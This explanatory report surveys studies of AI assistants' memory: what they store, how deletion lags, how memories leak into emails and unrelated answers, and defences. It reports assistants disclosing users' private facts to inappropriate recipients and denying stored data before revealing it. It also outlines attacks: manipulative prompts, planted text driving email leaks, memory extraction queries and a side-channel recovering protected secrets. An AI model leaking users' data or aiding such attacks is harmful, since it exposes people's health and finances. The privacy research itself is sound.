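Deletion also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. It may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In the work version of Copilot, Microsoft removes a fact from its record of chat history within seven days after the user deletes every chat that mentioned it, but an employer's rule that deletes Copilot chats after three months does not delete the memories made from them.

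Some controls that look like they delete information don't. Choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes the assistant bring up a subject less often but leaves the original text in place. Deletion can also miss copies of the text. Google and Anthropic both let people import memories from a rival assistant, and the imported copies remain after the user deletes the originals. If a personal account's model-improvement setting is on, OpenAI may train on its chats and remembered information, and no delete button removes text from a model's weights.

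### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

The help pages describe what the software is supposed to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT does save, using records donated by 80 regular users. The participants requested their records under EU law, which entitles people to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. The exported files log each use of "bio", the internal tool that writes ChatGPT's saved memories. The researchers found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people, and traced each one to the message that triggered it.

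Users had asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. This does not fully match OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details that the user has "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's main memory page is more accurate because it adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself.

The exact share is somewhat uncertain because Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the triggering message for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Forty-eight of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so if the search covered only English words, it missed requests in other languages. It could also have counted messages that used "save" in another sense. Neither problem is likely to reverse a ratio of more than twenty to one.

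Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label sensitive content in every entry, following the definitions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Of the participants, 54% had at least one specially protected entry, and 35% had at least one containing health information. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asks.

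Two researchers checked 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average, which is weak agreement for rare categories. If the researchers had found such data as rarely as GPT-4o did, a program that always answered "no" would have matched them more than 80% of the time. The 28% may also be far too low on a strict reading of the law, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Nearly every note filed under a named account could qualify.

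GPT-4o also classified 52% of entries as containing psychological information, and its judgments on this matched the researchers' 93% of the time. Some of these entries are intimate, such as a note that the user has been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. But 73% of the psychological entries recorded "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as a favourite kind of music.

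The entries were mostly accurate. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Dash and colleagues emphasize a different figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' text. They define grounding by how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's messages or earlier memories, so a memory can easily qualify if the user has a long history. The figure was 47% when they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it.

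The donated files show what ChatGPT saved, but not what it would disclose to someone who asked or whether a deleted memory stays deleted.

### Five assistants and two invented people

Jarin and colleagues tested both in June and July 2026 on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, an AI companion app. They had planned to test others, but Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory during the study, Mistral's free accounts allowed too few messages, and Grok's bot defences blocked the automated browser that typed the researchers' messages.

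The researchers opened free accounts for two invented people, each with 83 personal details in 11 groups. The details ranged from a favourite food to a social security number, a surgery date, a criminal record and suicidal thoughts. As with canaries, they chose rare values, so that a correct answer would probably come from the account rather than the model's general knowledge. For each person, they worked the details into about 13 ordinary chats, such as requests for help with an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

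The researchers then deleted the chats to isolate saved memory. They looked for the details on the assistant's memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each detail by name. The table gives the share of the 83 details that turned up at least once. The figures for specific questions, and all of Replika's figures in the last column, are calculated from differences and averages in the paper.

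| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 details, including all the financial details and 91% of the health details. Claude kept the fewest, 26, but these also included all the financial details.

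The memory page showed much less than the assistant could use. Jarin and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points between the details the page displayed and those that specific questions alone drew out. When they counted details found by any route, the average account held 48.9% of them, while the page displayed 20.7%. OpenAI's help page partly acknowledges this, stating that the memory summary may leave out less relevant details and some that come from other sources.

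Asking the assistant what it has stored is no more reliable as a check. Copilot denied having a user's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, then revealed it when given a more manipulative prompt. With old chats still available, Replika never gave the user's legal name in response to a direct question, but gave it 75% of the time when the prompt claimed urgency. Overall, asking for help with a task that needed the detail revealed about as much as asking directly, but it brought out different facts. The answers probably vary because the model receives only what the software retrieves for each message and can't search its whole database before answering "no".

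Slow deletion may explain some of the gap. The researchers had deleted the chats before this test. If a company still held information derived from them, the assistant could have used it even though it never appeared on the memory page.

### When pasted text contains the word "remember"

People regularly paste emails into assistants, and emails often contain phrases such as "remember that the surgery is on the 14th". The writer is addressing the recipient, but the model may treat the phrase as an instruction to save the date. To test this, Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing the invented person's details and such phrases, then asked for something ordinary, such as a summary, in the next message.

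With pasted text instead of ordinary chats, the share of details stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini and from 80.7% to 84.3% for ChatGPT. Replika's share fell by about 12 points. The types of detail stored also changed. Claude kept no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from the ordinary chats, but it kept half of them from pasted text. Gemini kept none of the "sensitive events", which include bankruptcy and bereavement, from the ordinary chats and all of them from pasted text.

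The word "remember" may not be the only cause of this increase. The pasted text presented the details in a single block, while the ordinary chats spread them over 10 to 14 turns. In a smaller trial with 12 details, most assistants saved more from pasted text than from explicit requests to remember one detail at a time, even though both contained the cue. A fairer test would be to paste the same text without the cue.

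### Forty-eight hours after deletion

Next, the researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memories through each assistant's own settings, waited 48 hours and asked again. Gemini didn't offer the delete-all option that Google's documentation described, so they deleted all activity there instead. The table shows what share of answers to specific questions revealed the correct detail. "Before" means with the chats deleted but saved memory still in place, and Replika's two figures in those columns are again approximate.

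| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Replika | 26% | 13.4% | 21% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

After deletion, ChatGPT still brought up one invented user's ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from a parent. Replika revealed mental-health details in about 69% of its answers about mental health, and in all such answers after the pasted-text test.

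Copilot's results are the strangest in the study. Deletion made almost no difference to leakage after the ordinary chats but nearly eliminated it after the pasted text. A single rule applied consistently is unlikely to produce both results. They could occur if deletion failed or ran late on some accounts, and because each test used only two invented people, one such account could change an average substantially.

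OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete a ChatGPT chat, so the result after 48 hours doesn't prove that it broke its own rules. A second test after a month would show whether deletion was slow or had failed. But Ruth would reasonably expect an assistant to stop using a memory as soon as she deletes it, whatever happens to the backups.

### What Gemini put in emails

The last test checked whether details left the assistant in emails. Only one of the five assistants, Gemini, would send an email by itself, so the researchers tested only that one, with its full memory on and after the pasted-text chats. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in an email the recipient received but not in the current conversation.

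Gemini leaked the detail in question 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 details (71%) reached the recipient at least once. They included a home address, a mother's maiden name, a user's immigration status and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers. It revealed fewer details in the earlier test, probably because it had no old chats to draw on.

The researchers assumed that a malicious or careless prompt had already reached the assistant, for example in text the user had pasted. The test therefore shows that an assistant can leak its memory through an email tool, but it gives little idea of how often this happens when people simply ask for help with their mail.

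### How reliable is the audit?

Automated judging weakened the personal-data figures in Dash and colleagues' study, but it is a strength here. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the known detail, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 99% of 500 sampled answers. Checking for a specific value is much easier than deciding what counts as personal data.

A more important limitation is that Jarin and colleagues describe no control account that had never received the details, so they can't say how many correct answers were lucky guesses. An assistant is unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis by chance, but the 83 details also include gender, country, language and marital status, which have few plausible answers. Gemini's score of 0% and Claude's of 0.6% after deletion suggest that correct guesses are rare for an assistant that admits it doesn't know. An assistant that tends to answer anyway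 could score higher with no memory. Asking the same questions from a new account would be an easy way to measure this guessing.

The test itself may also have raised the percentages. The researchers asked their questions in chats of about 20 turns each, which ChatGPT could also remember. If it revealed a diagnosis in one answer, later answers in the same chat or another could have drawn on that answer. This can't explain how a rare detail first reappeared.

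Other choices make the storage figures look high for an individual user. A detail counted as stored if it turned up once. Each percentage also corresponds to a whole number of details out of 83, so the researchers seem to have pooled the two people's results. Few real users reveal 83 facts, including their bank balance and a criminal record, in about 13 chats. However, the manipulative prompts were simple, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks might recover more.

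The products have also changed. Anthropic announced the new design of Claude's memory, with sensitive topics off by default, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Jarin and colleagues' account of deleting Claude's memories matches the menus of the older design, so their results probably describe that version. Microsoft released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026, after the tests had ended. Paid accounts, which the researchers did not test, may also behave differently.

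The exact rankings will therefore probably change. There is stronger evidence for a gap between what the memory page shows and what an assistant can recall, because the gap appeared in four of the five assistants when they were asked specific questions, and OpenAI's documentation allows for it.

### When the company fails

A user's control over stored text also depends on who owns the company. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the assets included the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. People had discussed suicidal thoughts and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. The data also contained internet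 addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. In its privacy policy, the company said it did not sell personal information for money. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a "therapist" character telling testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

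The legal dispute was over whether transferring chats to a new owner counts as selling them. The company said its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies and a coalition of 39 states and Washington, D.C. wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge only encouraged the company to consider one, but the court later ordered the appointment of one, according to North Carolina's attorney general and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

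The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose it. The company later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Its $10 million contract required a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent, and the seller's privacy promises would end at closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The draft contract had already omitted all nine conditions that the states wanted for user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Forty-two attorneys general then objected that nothing in the deal would require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

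Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 would transfer.

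This only partly meets the states' objection about minors. The company can exclude only the minors whose ages it knows, so the account of a child who registered as an adult could still transfer. The announcement also contains no commitment to delete the minors' chats. For the roughly 19 million adult accounts, moving the chats with the service preserves the purpose for which people wrote them. But the buyer's general commitment to high privacy standards is weaker than a duty in the contract or the court's order, which users or regulators could enforce.

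The buyer would also get Character.AI's models. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company built them from data it had no right to use. A user who deleted every chat before the sale closed could not remove any trace those chats had left in the models' weights. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to hand over the platform at the end of that month.

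## How does stored memory reach people who should not see it?

Ruth's saved notes can reach a stranger without a bankruptcy or a break-in, because assistants write to other people for their users. If she asks for an email to her landlord, it may include any of those notes. Emails that Gemini sent for Jarin and colleagues included saved details in this way. In tests of exposure and extraction, every reproduction of private text counts as a failure. That standard doesn't suit a memory, which is meant to bring up private details when they help. Researchers who study assistants therefore ask whether a detail went to the right person, and most of them rely on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

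### One health fact, two recipients

According to the theory, every social setting has norms about who may share what, and a flow of information respects privacy as long as it follows those norms. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms under which it is shared, such as medical confidentiality. Changing any of them can turn an appropriate flow into a violation.

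Suppose Ruth's assistant has saved the fact that she has high blood pressure. The fact belongs in a message asking her doctor for a check-up, but sharing it in a message to her landlord about the lease would break the norms between tenants and landlords. A filter that looks for medical words would block both messages or neither. The model therefore has to decide whether to share each fact with each recipient.

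### Ten invented people and their errands

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested how well models make such decisions. They generated ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts covering nine areas of life, such as health, finance, housing and legal matters. They also wrote 49 tasks with a named recipient, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan, and used about 46 of them per person.

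To decide which facts belonged in which message, the team had GPT-5 play three characters from well-known privacy surveys: one very protective, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. Each character judged every fact-task pair ten times, and the team kept a label only when all the judgments agreed. The average task had about 7 necessary facts, 84 inappropriate ones and 56 that counted as neither.

The model under test received all of a person's facts, in the format ChatGPT used for saved memories in September 2025, with an instruction to write a complete message to the recipient. It wrote five replies per task. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then listed the facts each reply stated in full.

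Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed where they were inappropriate at least once across all tasks and replies.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) | 44.4% | 54.0% |
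| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion weights) | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of facts that leaked at least once during the test, not the share of replies that leaked one. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in one reply, its chance of appearing at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average fact was inappropriate for about 26 tasks, or 130 replies, so even a 1% chance per reply would give it a 73% chance of leaking at least once.

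Leaks therefore accumulate as people use an assistant more. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks with one reply each. For a person with 147 facts, 9.6% is about 14, or roughly one new disclosure for every three messages. With five replies to each task, the share rose to 25.1% because the same prompt revealed different facts on different runs, so Ruth couldn't learn what her assistant tends to reveal by checking a single draft.

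Some of the leaks were serious. In a message negotiating a lease, a model told the landlord that a state board had suspended the user's nursing licence. Another message included the case number of a divorce and went to a human resources office. Models usually drew on the relevant area of the user's life but included too much from it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14% of those it didn't need. Adding inappropriate facts to the memory steadily increased GPT-5's violations without changing completeness.

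These rates could be too low or too high for a real assistant. The judge ignored facts that a message only hinted at, which lowers the rates. Including every fact in the model's input every time probably raises them, since some products retrieve only a few. GPT-5 also wrote the labels, and being tested against its own judgments of what is private may have given it an advantage over the other models. The researchers relied on earlier evidence that models' privacy judgments are about as strict as people's or stricter.

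*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticizes the dataset because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and many labels are missing from the released version. The first problem matters little when the model receives all the memories at once. The missing labels are at least partly deliberate, since the design leaves about 56 facts per task unlabeled.

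### Do newer models do better?

All the models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests newer models as agents that operate a computer, and distinguishes three kinds of leak. Claude Opus 4.7 had a leak rate of 12.5% for leaks involving the recipient, 9.3% for those involving the scope of the task, and 33.3% when forbidden information appeared next to what it needed on the screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked between 94.4% and 100% of the time on all three.

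These percentages count only the runs in which the agent got far enough in the task to produce something. When the researchers ran the two most careful agents in working apps, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 such runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. The samples are small, and the agents read the private details from a screen instead of a saved memory, but the results suggest that newer models differ widely and that even the best of them leak often.

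Assistants also leak more when the recipient can reply than they do in a single message. *Loose Lips* (2026) extends CIMemories to conversations between two AI agents and tests seven open models as the user's agent. For models that reason before answering, leakage rose up to threefold between one turn and six.

### Facts that turn up in the wrong conversation

A model can also bring up a memory inappropriately when the user is the only reader. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories, ten on average, and a question from an unrelated area of life. For instance, an answer about Ruth's headaches might bring up the exams she failed at school. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory, and a case failed if any of its three answers scored 3 or more.

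The median model failed in 53% of the 200 cases. GPT-5.2 failed least, at 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 failed most, at 91%. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, for memories about education in answers to medical questions. Some models also applied the user's traits to another person the user had asked about.

The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the 53% isn't an estimate for everyday use. As a control, they randomly swapped the memories between cases. Failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of them came from a particular memory that resembled the question in some way.

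Some models leaked little only because they made little use of their memory. Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 questions that required a saved fact. GPT-4o failed in only 13% of the unrelated cases, but it failed to use the relevant facts properly in 53% of those 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, with failure rates of 18% and 2%.

Nothing leaves Ruth's account in this test. But people forward answers, paste them into documents and show their screens to colleagues, and someone who asked about headaches may not notice a stray sentence about school before sharing the answer.

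### Secrets that no single conversation contains

The tests so far assume that somebody could mark each memory as sensitive. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*) studied sensitive facts that can be inferred only by combining several conversations. For example, a user asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in another conversation mentions the code used to book it. Later, the user pastes in a public directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Each note is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date. The assistant might then mention the counselling in something as ordinary as a packing list.

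The MemJoin benchmark contains 288 invented cases of this kind. Three models checked each case. All three had to agree that no single conversation supported the secret, and at least two had to recover it from the whole history. Six memory programs then processed the conversations in order and picked out up to five notes for a later task that didn't need the secret. An open model with nine billion weights did the task and was briefly instructed not to volunteer private facts.

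A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory program. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full conversations and zero when it received no history.

The lower disclosure rates are partly due to forgetting. The program with the fewest disclosures had kept and retrieved the service, place and date in only 60% of its runs. For all six programs, disclosures rose when the model received every stored note instead of a selection. Organizing the notes also created some leaks. With A-Mem, a program that links related notes, 15 cases leaked that had not leaked from the full conversations.

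Yang and colleagues then tested whether the connections between notes mattered as well as their contents. They replaced each name or identifier shared by several notes with a different label each time it appeared. The table covers the 207 cases in which the service, place and date all stayed visible after this change.

| What the model received | Disclosures before | Disclosures after |
|---|---|---|
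| Notes from A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Notes from MemGPT, another memory program | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| The full conversations, as separate items | 25.6% | 8.7% |

An operator that checks each note for sensitive words when saving it would therefore miss this kind of secret. Deleting one note might break the chain, but Ruth would have to know which one.

These tests used only open answering models, with 3 to 31 billion weights. Every memory program leaked with each of them, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%, and larger models were not consistently safer. Commercial assistants use much larger models, which may be better both at following the instruction and at joining the clues. The researchers had not yet had people check the answers systematically.

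### Memories that many people share

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. They save each request with its solution, and when a new request arrives, they add the most similar saved ones to the model's input as examples. The input can therefore contain one user's request while the model is answering another user.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes attacks on two agents, one that helps clinicians search health records and one that shops online. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 200 stored requests. Using 30 specially written queries and only a general idea of what each agent did, the researchers extracted 50 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The same number of queries extracted 31 requests when the health agent stored 50, and 59 when it stored 500, so a larger memory exposed more requests in total but a smaller share of them.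 Clinicians' requests can describe patients, who may never have used or heard of the agent.

Consumer assistants tie each memory to one account, which prevents leaks through memory shared between users. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), this separation isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can still reach a person's memory through the outside tools an agent uses.

The problem returns in systems where several people's agents work together. *PiSAs* (2026) includes tests of such a system running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies. Memory improved the completeness of the agents' work by 14 to 25 percentage points. Under the strictest privacy instruction, it also cut inappropriate disclosures in the agents' messages to each other from 9.9% to 6.4%. But the private details had moved into the memory, so the rate at which information was visible where it shouldn't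 have been rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, an increase that checking only the messages would have missed.

### What an answer gives away without stating it

Most of these tests use a judge that reads a message and looks for the private fact. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, investigated whether a fact in the model's input can leave a trace in answers that never mention it. They describe the attack as a game about a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hidden text mentions a pregnancy:

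1. Before the game, the attacker writes many texts of their own, some with the fact and some without. They put these into the same public model, send ordinary requests and record how the replies differ.
2. A challenger picks a hidden text at random and gives it to the model.
3. The attacker sends a few permitted requests and reads the replies.
4. For each possible answer b, the attacker multiplies the probabilities of the replies, L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × …, where p is a request and r the reply to it. The attacker then chooses the answer with the larger product.

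A model that must never reveal the digit 7 might write it only one time in fifty when asked for random digits, instead of the usual one time in ten. A list of 20 digits would then have a 67% chance of containing no 7, up from 12%. Two such lists would raise an attacker's odds that the model is guarding a 7 about 30-fold. A judge that looks for the secret in the text would not object to either list.

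In the main experiment, the researchers gave eight commercial models instructions containing a random number of one to eight digits and an order never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then trained small models to guess it from the commercial models' replies to harmless requests.

The attack recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit numbers in full from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a blind guess at a four-digit number succeeds one time in 10,000. When the attacker did not adapt each request to the digits already found, the figure for Claude was 44% instead of 82%. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

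Fairoze and colleagues report that neither GPT-5.4 nano nor Grok 4.1 Fast leaked above chance at four digits or more. However, they could guess the first digit of an eight-digit number more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast probably wasn't completely resistant. All these figures are the researchers' best results from many combinations of requests and methods.

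The proposed cause is the one in the example with the digit 7. A model that has orders to protect a number produces it less often than chance would, and the gap points to the number. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression and measure it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often chance would produce it)

A score of 1 means that the model never writes the secret, and 0 means that it writes it as often as chance would.

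Several results support this explanation. When the input contained other numbers of the same length, the attack recovered only the protected one. Stronger instructions to keep the number private also made the leak worse for some models. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker guessed 5% of digits correctly, below chance, after a one-line privacy request, but 64% after a long confidentiality policy. Across the eight models, leakage rose with suppression, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

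The correlation comes mostly from the gap between the models that leak and those that don't, and it is much weaker among the models that leak. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did but leaked less, so suppression can't fully explain the leaks.

The attack on numbers also requires that the attacker know how long the secret is and that the instructions single out a particular value to protect. A general request to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid. Most people's saved memories contain no instruction to protect a particular value, so this result applies more directly to an agent that holds a PIN under a strict rule than to Ruth's ordinary notes. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while stories and normal conversation leaked almost nothing.

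Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random sets of 15 from one person's memories in the CIMemories benchmark and had it write the benchmark's messages. A trained classifier then guessed from each message whether a given memory had been in the input. Its advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for DeepSeek-R1, which only looked for memories that the message spelled out.

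The classifier's lead shrank when its false alarms were limited to the judge's rate of 2.4%. It then detected 14.0% of the memories, while the judge detected 8.2%. The experiment covered a single fictional person, and the attacker had trained on that person's possible memories, which a landlord reading an email couldn't do. The judge counted only explicit statements, so some of the gap may come from hints that an attentive human reader would notice.

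Suppression is an unlikely cause here, because the CIMemories prompt tells the model to take the memories into account and doesn't name any to protect. The memories probably changed what the model chose to write about. If so, the violation rates in CIMemories and MemJoin are too low, because those tests count a memory as kept private whenever the text doesn't state it.

Fairoze and colleagues also used manipulative prompts to extract complete social security numbers from personal agents that refused to state them. They point out that an attacker has to study each public model only once and can then use the results against anyone who uses it.

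### Harmless training that loosens the norms

Later training also affects how carefully a model handles its memory. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five OpenAI models and an open Llama model on 3,000 invented office tasks. They used two versions of the training data, neither of which contained a privacy violation. In one, the assistant looked through the user's emails and files whenever this helped. In the other, the requests were the same and the answers equally useful, but the assistant asked before opening anything.

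The team then tested the models on situations unlike the office tasks. In PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios, a model reads a record of an agent's work and some details about the user, then has to choose the appropriate option. Models that had trained on the first version did 70.2% worse on average, relative to their original scores, so a model that had handled 90% of scenarios correctly would drop to about 27%. On CIMemories the average drop was 15%. The models that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause.

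Real training data had a smaller but similar effect. After training on conversations in which one person comforts another, two GPT models scored 20% and 24% worse on PrivacyLens, and customer support chats lowered their scores by 17% to 19%. School maths problems made almost no difference. Training on program code with added lines that print internal values lowered scores by about 19% and 20%, even though the code had nothing to do with people. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat anything in their input as free to use.

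Standard tests wouldn't reveal this. The models trained on comforting and support conversations scored within 2% of their original results on a test of harmful agent behaviour, and their general knowledge held steady or improved. A company could fine-tune an assistant to sound warmer, find no loss of safety or ability in such tests, and release a model that is more likely to share private information, such as telling a landlord about a user's diagnosis.

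The models were GPT-4.1 and older models, plus a small Llama, and PrivacyLens measures which option a model picks, not what it would write in an email. The effect seems to require changing the weights. When the researchers put up to 256 examples of the eager assistant into the model's input instead of training on them, they found no significant decline. Putting Ruth's saved conversations in her assistant's input would therefore probably not loosen its norms, but training on them might.

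## What can protect an assistant's stored memory?

User-level differential privacy doesn't suit a stored memory or a personal model, because Ruth wants her own details back exactly. Joint differential privacy suits a memory better because it limits only what other people receive, but it is still too strict. When Ruth asks for an email to her doctor about her blood pressure, the email has to depend on her notes.

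An assistant's memory therefore needs controls on who receives each fact and when. Researchers have tried adding these controls on the user's device, in the software that assembles the model's input, and in the model's training.

### Checking the audience first

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for assistants that talk to other people as well as to their owner. The software tags each memory with its audience A, meaning everyone who was in the conversation where the memory arose. On each later turn it works out the set V of people who can see the current conversation, and it puts the memory into the model's input only if

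V ⊆ A

so that every current viewer already belonged to the memory's audience. Suppose Ruth's assistant takes part in a group chat with Ann and Ben and also in a separate chat with Ruth and Ben. It can use something from the group when only Ruth and Ben are there. It can't use something from the smaller chat in the group, because Ann wasn't present. When Ruth is alone with the assistant, it can use everything. If the software can't tell who is present, it admits only memories that anybody may see.

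Some memory products instead tag each item with a user's name, which doesn't separate what Ben said privately from what he said in front of Ann. The audience rule also limits the spread of planted text, since a false memory that someone inserts through the group chat can resurface only among people from that group.

In 79 invented scenarios, the model's input always included the permitted facts and never included a forbidden one. In all 16 scenarios that tested the fallback, the software admitted only public memories. The rule is a simple comparison of two lists, so these results mainly confirm that the software applies it everywhere. Summaries that combine facts from several conversations are an exception. The software can't check them fact by fact, so it withholds them from everyone except the owner.

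The rule depends on the messaging service reporting correctly who is present. It also blocks some harmless uses. If Ann and Ben each told Ruth about the same party in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when they are all together.

A larger gap is that the rule would not prevent leaks through emails like those in the tests by Jarin and colleagues and by Mireshghallah and colleagues. Ruth is normally alone with her assistant when she asks it to write to her landlord, so the rule lets the assistant use every memory, including her diagnosis. Liu leaves the safety of an assistant's actions out of scope. An operator could keep the diagnosis out of the email by counting the landlord as a viewer, but the same change would keep it out of an email to her doctor, unless the doctor had been in the conversation where Ruth mentioned it.

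### Sorting memories by topic

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests a milder change. A separate model sorts the saved facts under headings such as health, finance and housing, and the assistant's model still receives all of them. The researchers ran seven models on PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues' test of whether a memory turns up in an unrelated answer. The table gives average failure rates, and the leakage figures for the two kinds of heading are calculated from the reported reductions.

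| What the model received | Memory leaked into an unrelated answer | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| One plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | about 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings that the sorting model could add to | about 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage for all seven models without making them less useful, but almost half of the cases still failed. Leaving memories out of the input reduced leakage much more. The software dropped any memory whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold, which also removed most of the memories that would have helped. A different threshold might give a better balance, but similarity is only a rough indicator of whether a memory is needed to answer the question.

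Headings also do little to protect the facts most likely to leak. When *PiSAs* tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a workplace assistant, it passed on only 0.2% of the personal details unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of the details that merely looked relevant and 35.7% of the private ones attached to something the task needed. For example, a colleague may need to know that Ruth is busy from ten to eleven but not that she has a medical appointment, and both facts would be under the same heading.

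Storing each person's information separately has a stronger effect. Across eight models in the same benchmark, a single agent with everybody's information passed on an average of 36.8% of the inappropriate facts, compared with 19.0% when each person had their own agent holding only their information. But the separate agents had to ask each other for what they needed and often missed it. With Claude Fable 5.1, the share of necessary facts collected fell from 98.7% to 67.5%.

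### Placeholders made on the user's device

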